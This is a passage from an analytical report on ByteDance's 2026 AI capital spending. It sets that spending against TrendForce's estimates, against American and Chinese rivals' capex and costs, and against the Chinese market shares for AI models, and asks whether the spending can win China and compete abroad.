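nine companies: $830 billion ÷ 1.79 = $464 billion

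The $23 billion difference falls between the two reported figures for ByteDance's 2025 spending, about $22 billion and $25 billion. This is only an inference from rounded numbers, and rounding alone could put the difference anywhere from about $17 billion to $28 billion.

TrendForce was also still revising its 2025 figures for the original eight. In October, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) put their 2025 total at more than $420 billion. A month later, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast 40% growth, which implies a 2025 total of about $429 billion. Another revision of that size between February and May could account for a good part of the $23 billion.

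The May release described the change in growth from 61% to 79% as an upward revision, but the first figure covered eight companies and the second covered nine. If TrendForce assumed about $23.5 billion for ByteDance, adding the company accounted for roughly a fifth of the $120 billion increase in the total.

### From $830 billion to $957 billion

TrendForce has raised the total several times since May.

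| Date in 2026 | 2026 total | Growth | Implied 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | $830 billion | 79% | $464 billion |
| 3 August | $886.7 billion | about 90% | $467 billion |
| 25 August | about $920 billion (inferred) | 98% | – |
| 14 October | $957 billion | 106% | $465 billion |

The implied 2025 total has hardly moved since TrendForce added ByteDance, so the increases come from higher expectations for 2026.

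The $886.7 billion comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), which also splits the spending by country. The five American companies account for nearly 90%, which leaves the four Chinese companies a little over 10%, or perhaps $90–105 billion. If ByteDance accounted for $70 billion of that, the other three would have $20–35 billion for the year, which they would have spent by about the end of September. So TrendForce doesn't appear to have adopted Bloomberg's figure in August either.

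It had probably gone above Feng's, though. TrendForce expected the four Chinese companies' combined spending to grow by more than 80%, with "the largest increase" at ByteDance. If that means the fastest growth, ByteDance would spend more than $39.6 billion, which is 80% above $22 billion. If it means the most additional money, ByteDance would account for more than a quarter of the roughly $40 billion increase, which puts its spending above $32 billion.

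The newest revision is harder to interpret because it has no split by company. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) gives a total of more than $957 billion. That is $70 billion higher than the 3 August total, although Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had not changed their published guidance in between. TrendForce must have raised its figures for Oracle or the Chinese companies, or expected the four American companies to exceed their guidance. A higher figure for ByteDance could be part of the increase, but the match with Bloomberg's $70 billion is not evidence of this.

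TrendForce now expects the nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60% from 2026. In August it expected about $1.3 trillion. 金融界 lists three reasons for the faster growth: more expensive servers, higher quotes for scarce parts, and suppliers that want payment in advance. None of these gives the buyer more computing. TrendForce also expects the value of AI servers to rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped rises by 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. If ByteDance increased its spending by 43%, from $70 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2027, it would get roughly the same number of servers in both years. The 2027 servers would be more powerful, since the industry is moving to larger systems that fill a whole rack.

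### ByteDance beside its rivals

The American companies updated their 2026 plans in late October, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion. The last two columns show ByteDance's spending as a share of each company's, using the midpoint of any range.

| Company | Guidance for 2026 | ByteDance at $30 billion | ByteDance at $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 14% | 32% |
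| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 15% | 35% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 18% | 41% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 21% | 50% |

Meta is the closest match because it also earns its money from ads in social feeds and runs its own AI models. ByteDance would spend a fifth as much as Meta by Feng's figure and half as much by Bloomberg's. Even at $70 billion, its spending for the year would be less than Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital spending from July to September.

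The comparison is similar for chip numbers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 2.25 million a year. At this rate, Amazon would install 20,000 chips, the smaller of ByteDance's two reported H200 orders, in just over three days, and about 700,000, the larger order, in less than four months. Many of Amazon's chips are its own designs and slower than an H200, so the gap in computing power is narrower than the gap in chip numbers.

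ByteDance's Chinese rivals are much closer in size. They don't give annual guidance in the same way, so it is easier to compare quarters.

| Company | Quarter in 2026 | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April–June | 67.8 billion yuan ($10.1 billion) |
| Alibaba | July–September | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) |
| Tencent | April–June | 59 billion yuan ($8.8 billion) |
| Baidu | April–June | about $1 billion (inferred) |
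| ByteDance at $30 billion a year | Average | $7.5 billion |
| ByteDance at $70 billion a year | Average | $17.5 billion |

The figures for Alibaba come from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Baidu's figure is the $20 billion that Everlyn and colleagues counted for the three companies together, minus the amounts for Alibaba and Tencent.

Under Feng's budget, ByteDance would spend about as much per quarter as Alibaba did in its slower quarter, and less than either Alibaba or Tencent did in the spring. This is hard to reconcile with Everlyn and colleagues, who call ByteDance "the largest spender of all". They may have relied on Bloomberg's report, or on ByteDance's lead in earlier years. But if they are right about 2026, ByteDance must spend well over $30 billion that year, because Alibaba spent $17.6 billion in just two quarters.

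A single quarter can be misleading, however, because spending fluctuates. Alibaba's capex fell by about 25% from the spring quarter to the summer quarter, but was still 60% higher than a year earlier. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that the company attributed the annual rise partly to more expensive chip components and the timing of its purchases, and also to more computing capacity and extra CPUs for agents. The annual rise had been 75% in the spring quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). Alibaba expects to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

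Like the Chinese companies, some of the American ones are spending more cash than they bring in. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September, about twice the shortfall estimated for ByteDance if it spends $70 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion). Microsoft had positive free cash flow of about $18.6 billion in the same three months (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*).

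### What each company counts

These comparisons are less exact than they look in the tables, partly because the companies' financial years differ. Microsoft's begins in July and Alibaba's in April, so July to September 2026 was the first quarter of Microsoft's financial year 2027 and the second of Alibaba's. Microsoft's annual guidance in the table is for the calendar year, though (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*).

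Microsoft's figure has also fallen from $190 billion in April, though its plans haven't changed much. About $15 billion of the drop came from the change in lease accounting. The other $5 billion came in October, when outside companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

Leases affect the quarterly figures too. 罗 gives Microsoft's cash capex for July to September as $39.4 billion. Fitzgerald puts the combined spending of the four American companies at more than $210 billion, and subtracting the other three leaves at least $45 billion for Microsoft. The difference of roughly $6 billion is presumably long-term finance leases.

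Amazon affects TrendForce's total the most. In May, TrendForce expected AWS to spend more than $230 billion, although Amazon's guidance for the whole company, including robots and satellites, was $200 billion. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the same share of the current $220 billion guidance would be $143 billion. TrendForce's "AWS" figure must therefore cover all of Amazon, and TrendForce used the name "Amazon" in its August list.

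That still leaves a gap of $30 billion, probably because TrendForce is counting something that Amazon's guidance leaves out. TrendForce gave the growth as "over 50%", which implies 2025 spending of up to about $153 billion, but Amazon reported $128 billion. TrendForce therefore seems to be $25–30 billion higher in both years. Finance leases are a likely candidate, because Amazon describes its guidance as "cash CapEx". TrendForce may have expected Amazon to raise its 2026 guidance, as Amazon did in July by $20 billion, but that would not explain the difference for 2025.

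For this reason, the estimate of how much of TrendForce's total remains for ByteDance has to use TrendForce's own figure for Amazon. Using Amazon's guidance instead would add $30 billion to the estimate, as much as Feng's entire budget.

Comparing total capex also understates ByteDance's relative spending on equipment, because ByteDance rents data centres and so spends a larger share of its capex on equipment than Alphabet does. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical-infrastructure investment in the third quarter on servers and networks and 35% on data centres. If that split applied to its whole $200 billion, it would spend $130 billion on equipment. If equipment made up 90% of ByteDance's capex, ByteDance would spend $27 billion on it under the 200 billion yuan budget, or $63 billion under the $70 billion figure. Those amounts are 21% and 48% of Alphabet's equipment spending, while ByteDance's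 total capex would be 15% or 35% of Alphabet's.

The correction is too generous if it ignores American companies' leases. Meta has committed to invest only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Roughly $33 billion of construction will therefore not appear in Meta's capex. Alphabet had $152 billion of future leases and other obligations at the end of September.

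### Goldman Sachs' $70 billion

In November 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that China's top internet companies would together invest more than $70 billion in 2026, though they didn't list the companies. By May, Bloomberg was reporting that ByteDance alone might spend about that much.

Goldman's analysts also expected the Chinese total to be 15–20% of what the largest American cloud companies would spend, which implies $350–470 billion for the Americans. Four of those American companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion, so US spending is also far above the forecast. The ratio between the countries depends heavily on ByteDance. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent at their second-quarter pace all year, they would together spend $80 billion. Adding $30 billion from ByteDance would bring the Chinese total to about 14% of the roughly $800 billion that TrendForce's August figures imply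 for the five American companies, while adding $70 billion would bring it to 19%. Both percentages are probably a little high, since Alibaba's spending fell in the summer.

### What a dollar buys in China and the US

ByteDance's money buys more buildings and electricity than its rivals' does. Everlyn and colleagues found that the West can't build as fast as China or at as low a cost per unit of capacity. They describe China as largely free of the power constraints, labour shortages and public protests that delay American projects. China's grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

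But buildings and electricity are a small part of the cost of AI computing. The table compares the cost of 100 megawatts of AI computing in the US with the cost of the same amount of computing in China. It uses $3.3 million per megawatt for Chinese buildings, based on ByteDance's Datong project, and the earlier figure of $35 million per megawatt for equipment. It assumes that American buildings cost $10 million per megawatt and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the US and 5 cents in China. The last column assumes that Chinese chips use twice as much power for the same work but cost the same per unit of computing.

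| | US | China, same chips | China, less efficient chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 100 MW | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| Buildings | $1.00 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.66 billion |
| Equipment | $3.50 billion | $3.50 billion | $3.50 billion |
| Electricity for five years | $0.35 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Total | $4.85 billion | $4.05 billion | $4.60 billion |

With the same chips, computing in China would cost about 17% less. With the less efficient chips, the saving shrinks to 5%, and it disappears if Chinese equipment costs over 7% more per unit of computing.

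This comparison still overstates China's advantage, because a building outlasts several generations of servers. If it lasts twenty years, only a quarter of its cost belongs to the first five. The totals then become $4.10 billion in the US, $3.80 billion in China with the same chips, and $4.10 billion in China with the less efficient ones. So China's cheaper construction and power roughly offset the cost of using chips that need twice the electricity, but they can't also offset a higher chip price for the same amount of computing.

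ByteDance would see most of the construction saving as lower rent rather than lower capex. TrendForce calls ByteDance the most geographically aggressive of the Chinese cloud companies, with TikTok operations in eight countries. The saving doesn't apply to what it spends in countries such as Thailand or Finland, where it pays local prices.

China's faster construction may matter more than its lower costs, since late data centres have already held back Microsoft's spending. But in China ByteDance is more likely to run short of chips than of space, whereas American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips and sometimes have to wait for data centres to put them in.

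## Whether spending can win the Chinese market and challenge US companies

Bloomberg reported in May that ByteDance aimed to use the extra spending to lead China's AI market and challenge the top American companies abroad. The second aim is much harder. In China, ByteDance already has the most popular chatbot and, by one common measure, earns more than anyone else from selling AI models to businesses. Abroad it has TikTok and a successful video model, but very little cloud business compared with Amazon or Microsoft.

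### What leading in China would mean

For consumer assistants, leading usually means having the most users. The research firm QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users of the Doubao app in September 2026, against 158 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 123 million for the start-up DeepSeek, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026). Of the 546 million people who used AI apps, about three-quarters used Doubao that month.

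Sales of models to businesses are usually measured by revenue from "model as a service", in which customers send requests to a model in the provider's cloud and typically pay by usage. IDC put this market at 10.63 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, almost ten times its size a year earlier, according to *中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长* (2026), an article by IDC analyst Hong Wanting in 电子产品世界. Volcano Engine had 45.1% of the revenue and Alibaba 25.2%.

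On 29 October, Alibaba and Volcano Engine both announced that they ranked first, citing the same IDC report. AIX财经's *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？* (2026) explained that Alibaba was counting only language models, where it had 46.6% of revenue. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had 10.6% and Volcano Engine 10.2%. Language models bring in 47% of the whole market's revenue, so Volcano Engine earned only about 0.5 billion of its 4.8 billion yuan from them.

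The other 4.28 billion yuan came from video and other kinds of model. IDC didn't publish Volcano Engine's share of video, but its totals set a minimum. All providers together earned 2.15 billion yuan from models that handle neither language nor video. Even if Volcano Engine had earned all of that, its video revenue would be:

4.28 billion − 2.15 billion = 2.13 billion yuan

That is 61% of the 3.48 billion yuan that Chinese businesses spent on video models, so ByteDance's Seedance is clearly ahead in this market.

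General cloud services, such as servers, storage and databases, are a much larger business, and Alibaba leads it. Alibaba had 36% of the Chinese cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, more than Huawei and Tencent combined, according to the research firm Omdia. IDC's narrower category of AI cloud was worth 68.4 billion yuan in 2025, and 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026) reports that Alibaba had twice ByteDance's share.

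| Market in China | Measure | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants | Monthly users, September 2026 | 419 million | 158 million |
| Video models for businesses | Revenue, first half of 2026 | at least 61% (inferred) | at most 10% (inferred) |
| Language models for businesses | Revenue, first half of 2026 | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| AI cloud | Revenue, 2025 | 14.7% | 29.7% |

Similar market shares can bring in very different revenue, as the car industry shows. 象先志's *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Alibaba had 45.1% of the market for cloud infrastructure for carmakers, and Volcano Engine had 45% of the market for AI systems for car cockpits. The first market was worth 8.34 billion yuan and the second only 0.71 billion, so Alibaba's share was worth nearly twelve times as much as Volcano Engine's.

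ByteDance already leads in consumer assistants and video. To lead the Chinese AI market as a whole, it would also have to overtake Alibaba in language models for businesses, and probably in cloud services.

### The case for spending more

The argument that a bigger budget could achieve this has four steps:

1. Demand will fill the new capacity.
2. A shortage of computing is what holds ByteDance back.
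3. Money can buy the missing computing.
4. More computing will bring users and revenue that rivals can't match.

If the first step is wrong, ByteDance ends up with idle servers. If the second or fourth is wrong, it could use all its servers and still not overtake its competitors.

### Will demand fill the capacity?

Doubao's models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June. By then, more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine, twice as many as at the end of 2025, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

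Most of these tokens don't seem to come from paying businesses, though. IDC counted 2,858 trillion tokens for the entire model-service market in the first half of 2026, or about 16 trillion a day. Doubao's models alone handled 120 trillion a day in March. Even if Volcano Engine had served every token in IDC's count, outside customers would have accounted for only about an eighth of Doubao's traffic. The rest presumably comes from the Doubao app, Douyin and ByteDance's other products. That traffic can fill many servers, but ByteDance has to earn back their cost through advertising, shopping or subscriptions.

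Demand from paying customers is growing quickly too. IDC's figures show the market's revenue growing almost tenfold in a year and the number of tokens a little over fivefold, which implies that revenue per token rose by about 86%. The shift to video, which costs more to generate, probably explains much of that rise.

Office agents could need even more computing. Tencent's WorkBuddy, which carries out office tasks, had more than 10 million daily users in early November and used over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). That is about 10 million tokens per user per day. ByteDance's competing product, Doubao Work, has more than 8 million daily users. If those users each used as many tokens as WorkBuddy's, they would add 80 trillion a day, nearly half of all Doubao traffic in June.

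WorkBuddy also shows that this kind of demand can bring in little revenue. Its sales were running at more than $500 million a year, or about 1.4 cents (0.09 yuan) per million tokens. ByteDance's lowest rate for Doubao 2.1 Pro, which applies to text the system has already processed and stored, is 1.2 yuan per million. Tencent probably uses cheaper models for much of the work, and many users may pay nothing. But a company that fills its data centres at 0.09 yuan per million tokens will take a long time to recover its costs.

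Other signs also point to slower growth. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), so it gained nearly 10% by September. Over the same three months, the average user's time in the app fell by 7.8%, to 132.5 minutes a month, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Total time spent in Doubao therefore rose by only about 1%. DeepSeek lost users, but those who remained spent more time in it, so its total rose by about 4%.

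Hong thinks the Chinese market for coding models, one of the earliest large uses, is close to saturation. In September, 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* reported that the market for AI-made short dramas, another major use, had peaked and that Seedance was getting cheaper. Seedance's customers had almost no bargaining power in the first half of the year.

Lower prices could make video affordable for more customers, and Hong expects video to remain the market segment with the most room to grow. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) suggests that ByteDance will soon give customers a new reason to buy. ByteDance will probably find uses for its new servers, but it is much less certain that those uses will earn enough to cover the servers' cost.

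### The overbuilding objection

Some people think China already has too many data centres. In July 2025, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, published remarks in which Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Xi was concerned that local governments were all backing the same industries, which can leave a country with half-empty data centres.

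Everlyn and colleagues accept that data center vacancy in China is high, but they argue that the country overbuilt space for many small tenants while running short of AI capacity. Empty racks in older data centers are therefore poor evidence that ByteDance is buying too many AI servers.

This reply is convincing for 2026, but less so for later years. A shortage encourages every company to order at once, and the equipment arrives months or years later. If Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all expand for the same customers, today's shortage could turn into a surplus by 2028, even though each order looked sensible at the time.

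ByteDance would lose less on buildings than most companies, because it rents nearly all its data-centre space in China and the leases eventually end. Its risk is in the servers. By the earlier estimate, 100 megawatts of AI computing needs about $3.5 billion of equipment, which loses $0.7 billion of value a year whether or not anyone uses it. If ByteDance ran that equipment at 30% of capacity instead of 60%, the hardware cost of each token would double.

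ByteDance has an unusual use for spare capacity, since many of the same chips can rank videos and advertisements. A start-up that sells only access to a language model has no comparable second use. But the gains from larger ranking models come only a percent or two at a time, so Douyin couldn't profitably use an unlimited number of servers.

### Is computing what holds ByteDance back?

ByteDance's research team, Seed, seems to think spending can help close the gap with global rivals. It plans to catch up mainly by expanding pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and by improving its data and training efficiency, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts in Race* (2026). Larger pre-training runs need more chips.

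Hong expects computing to be the hardest advantage for rivals to copy in the long run, because cheap and reliable access to chips takes years of investment and supplier relationships. Rivals can close a gap in model quality faster with talent and money. But in the short run, Hong considers model quality and efficiency more important than the amount of hardware.

The last two years are a partial test of this idea. ByteDance's capital spending was about $25 billion in 2025, compared with $19 billion at Alibaba and $12 billion at Tencent, according to Asia Tech Review. Yet in the first half of 2026, Alibaba earned more than four times as much as ByteDance from selling language models to businesses. Zhipu, a far smaller company than either, also earned slightly more than ByteDance.

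AIX财经 reported other reasons for these results. Wang Man, who sells model services for a cloud company, said demand for coding models was growing, and many Chinese coding customers see Zhipu's GLM as a substitute for Anthropic's Claude. Jiang Qingyun, who develops AI agents, pointed to the open-source community and developer base around Alibaba's Qwen. Companies already on Alibaba's cloud can also add a model without setting up anything new. More chips wouldn't directly give ByteDance any of these advantages.

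The test is imperfect because nobody outside ByteDance knows how much of the $25 billion went to Douyin's and TikTok's feeds. ByteDance may have spent less than Alibaba on language models despite spending more in total. Even so, a shortage of computing can't fully explain why ByteDance sells less than Zhipu, which has much less computing.

### How good ByteDance's models are

When ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, it said the model was in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also claimed the world's best results for operating a mobile phone and a clear lead over Gemini on two tests of video understanding. ByteDance made these comparisons itself at the launch event, and all three American companies have since released stronger models.

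ByteDance's customers evidently want other models as well. On 12 November, Doubao Work added Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from Chinese competitors (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). It had previously offered only Doubao's own models. Tencent also includes DeepSeek in WorkBuddy, so office customers may simply expect a choice of models. But ByteDance would have had less reason to add competitors' models if Doubao were clearly the best choice for office work.

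In video, by contrast, ByteDance's Seedance is the state of the art according to Everlyn and colleagues, who have no obvious reason to flatter the company. 钛媒体 reported in September that Seedance had led the rankings for half a year. Marketing is also a much less likely explanation for its share of business revenue than for a launch-day test score.

ByteDance is at or near the front in video models and behind the leading American companies in language models. Its position among Chinese developers of language models is less clear. It is well behind Alibaba and about level with Zhipu in business revenue, but revenue depends on sales staff and existing contracts as well as on model quality.

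### Can money buy the computing?

Export licences and limited factory capacity already restrict what ByteDance can buy, though Chinese chips can replace some of the imports. Yicai Global reports that ByteDance's Seed team has finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. This is good evidence that domestic chips can train a modern language model, though it doesn't show that they can do so as cheaply as Nvidia's or on the scale of the largest American models.

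Substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the circuit board beneath it, are also scarce. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reported that ByteDance was competing for them with Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon and the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030.

Spending 100 billion yuan on substrates would take half of ByteDance's 200 billion yuan budget for 2026. If substrates made up a tenth of the cost of a finished AI chip, it would also imply 1 trillion yuan of chips a year. The figure may therefore include other parts, or it may be wrong. The shortage is more plausible, because substrate makers need time to expand. Until they do, a bigger budget mostly lets ByteDance outbid other Chinese companies for the same supply.

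Outbidding Alibaba and Tencent could help ByteDance lead in China by leaving them with fewer chips, but it would not narrow the gap with American companies, which can buy Nvidia's best chips freely.

### Does more computing bring users and revenue?

More computing can help ByteDance win customers in a few ways. It can train better models, give away more free use, answer faster at busy times and charge less. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of input and 30 yuan per million of output. Suppose an agent reads 1 million tokens, 80% of them at the stored-text rate of 1.2 yuan, and writes 50,000. The bill would be:

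(0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 1.2) + (0.05 × 30) = 3.66 yuan

That is about 54 cents. ByteDance says its prices are nearly 80% below those of Anthropic's leading models, so by its estimate the same job on Claude would cost up to 18 yuan.

Volcano Engine's recent results support the idea that size helps. Its revenue from model services rose about twelvefold in a year, from 0.4 billion to 4.8 billion yuan, as the market grew almost tenfold and its share rose from 37.5% to 45.1%. The two largest providers increased their combined share from 58.5% to 70.3%, and Hong expects control of computing to become even more concentrated.

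But Tencent's experience with WorkBuddy suggests that access to customers can matter as much as spending. Tencent spent less than half as much as ByteDance on capex in 2025, yet its office agent has more daily users, partly because it can draw on WeChat's users. 财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) judged that Doubao Work was better at making money, but the published figures don't clearly support this. Doubao Work has about $300 million a year in recurring revenue from businesses, or $37 per daily user, while WorkBuddy's total sales are about $50 per daily user. Doubao Work may also earn money from individuals, which would narrow the gap.

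Governments, banks, energy companies and manufacturers often run models on their own premises instead of in a provider's data centre, to keep control of their data. IDC valued this market at 2.88 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. ByteDance can sell these customers a model and technical help, but its own servers give it no advantage in this market.

At the pace of the first half, the entire Chinese model-service market is worth about 21 billion yuan a year. Even if ByteDance captured all of it, the revenue would cover only about a tenth of a 200 billion yuan budget and less than a twentieth of $70 billion. The case for spending therefore depends on rapid growth. If the market grew tenfold again in a year, it would exceed 200 billion yuan, and a 45% share would bring in more than 90 billion. But growth that fast rarely lasts, and price competition tends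 to get worse as companies add capacity.

Doubao's users are an even larger audience, and ByteDance has barely tried to make money from them. The app was earning less than 1 million yuan a day. In September, ByteDance was reportedly cutting a team of about 50 people who worked on chat strategy and evaluation by roughly half, and moving some of them to work on making money from Doubao, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). If each of Doubao's 419 million monthly users brought in 5 yuan a month from advertising, shopping or subscriptions, that would be 25 billion yuan a year, more than the whole model-service market. ByteDance knows how to earn money from free apps, so Doubao may be its best chance of recovering the investment.

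### Challenging American companies abroad

ByteDance's main AI products abroad are the features in TikTok and its video editor CapCut, and the models it sells through BytePlus, which offers many of Volcano Engine's services outside China. ByteDance doesn't publish BytePlus's revenue. The best clue is TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr.

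Volcano Engine's video revenue in China was between 2.13 billion and 3.48 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, based on IDC's figures. If nearly all of that came from Seedance, and its overseas sales were equally large, Seedance earned roughly $310 million to $510 million abroad in six months, or $0.6 billion to $1 billion a year at that rate.

ByteDance is far from challenging Amazon or Microsoft in general cloud services. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, Microsoft's Azure passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025, and both have grown since. Seedance's overseas sales would be less than 1% of Amazon's cloud revenue. Even the $70 billion budget wouldn't close the gap quickly, because Amazon plans to spend three times as much this year and already has the customers.

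ByteDance has a better chance in video generation, where it doesn't have to persuade companies to move their databases. In October, it gave 20 studios and directors around the world access to a version of Seedance 2.5 that produces 4K video, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Hong notes that prices and profit margins for model services are also generally higher outside China.

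Some customers reach Seedance through other companies. 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* describes Higgsfield, an American start-up with about 150 staff that makes no models of its own and offers Seedance alongside Google's Veo and the Chinese model Kling. Higgsfield brings Seedance to people who might never open an account with a Chinese cloud company, but it keeps the customer relationship and can promote a different model as soon as a better or cheaper one appears.

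### Trust, data and copyright

More servers would do little about the other reasons foreign customers might avoid ByteDance. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. A bank or hospital choosing a language model has to consider the same risk with much more sensitive documents. Storing the data in Finland or Thailand helps legally, but the parent company is still in Beijing and subject to Chinese law.

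This may be one reason Seedance sells better abroad than Doubao does. A request for a ten-second shoe advertisement rarely includes confidential information, but an office agent needs access to a company's email and files. To win that kind of work in the US or Europe, ByteDance would need customers' trust, which it can't gain through one year of spending.

In February 2026, soon after ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0, Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and the Motion Picture Association accused the service of using American films without permission on a massive scale. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. A studio that broadcasts a Seedance clip could face a copyright claim if the clip resembles someone else's character, so large customers will probably want ByteDance to promise compensation for such claims before they use the model widely. Licences and stricter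 filters would raise the cost of each video or limit what customers can make.

The November export rule also puts ByteDance's best foreign product at a disadvantage, because the exemption for recommendation systems covers TikTok's feed but not Seedance. ByteDance or its suppliers would need licences to serve many more foreign customers from rented American chips. Otherwise, ByteDance would have to generate the videos on slower chips or in China. Generating them in China would add a small delay because of the distance, and would raise the same questions of trust about data.
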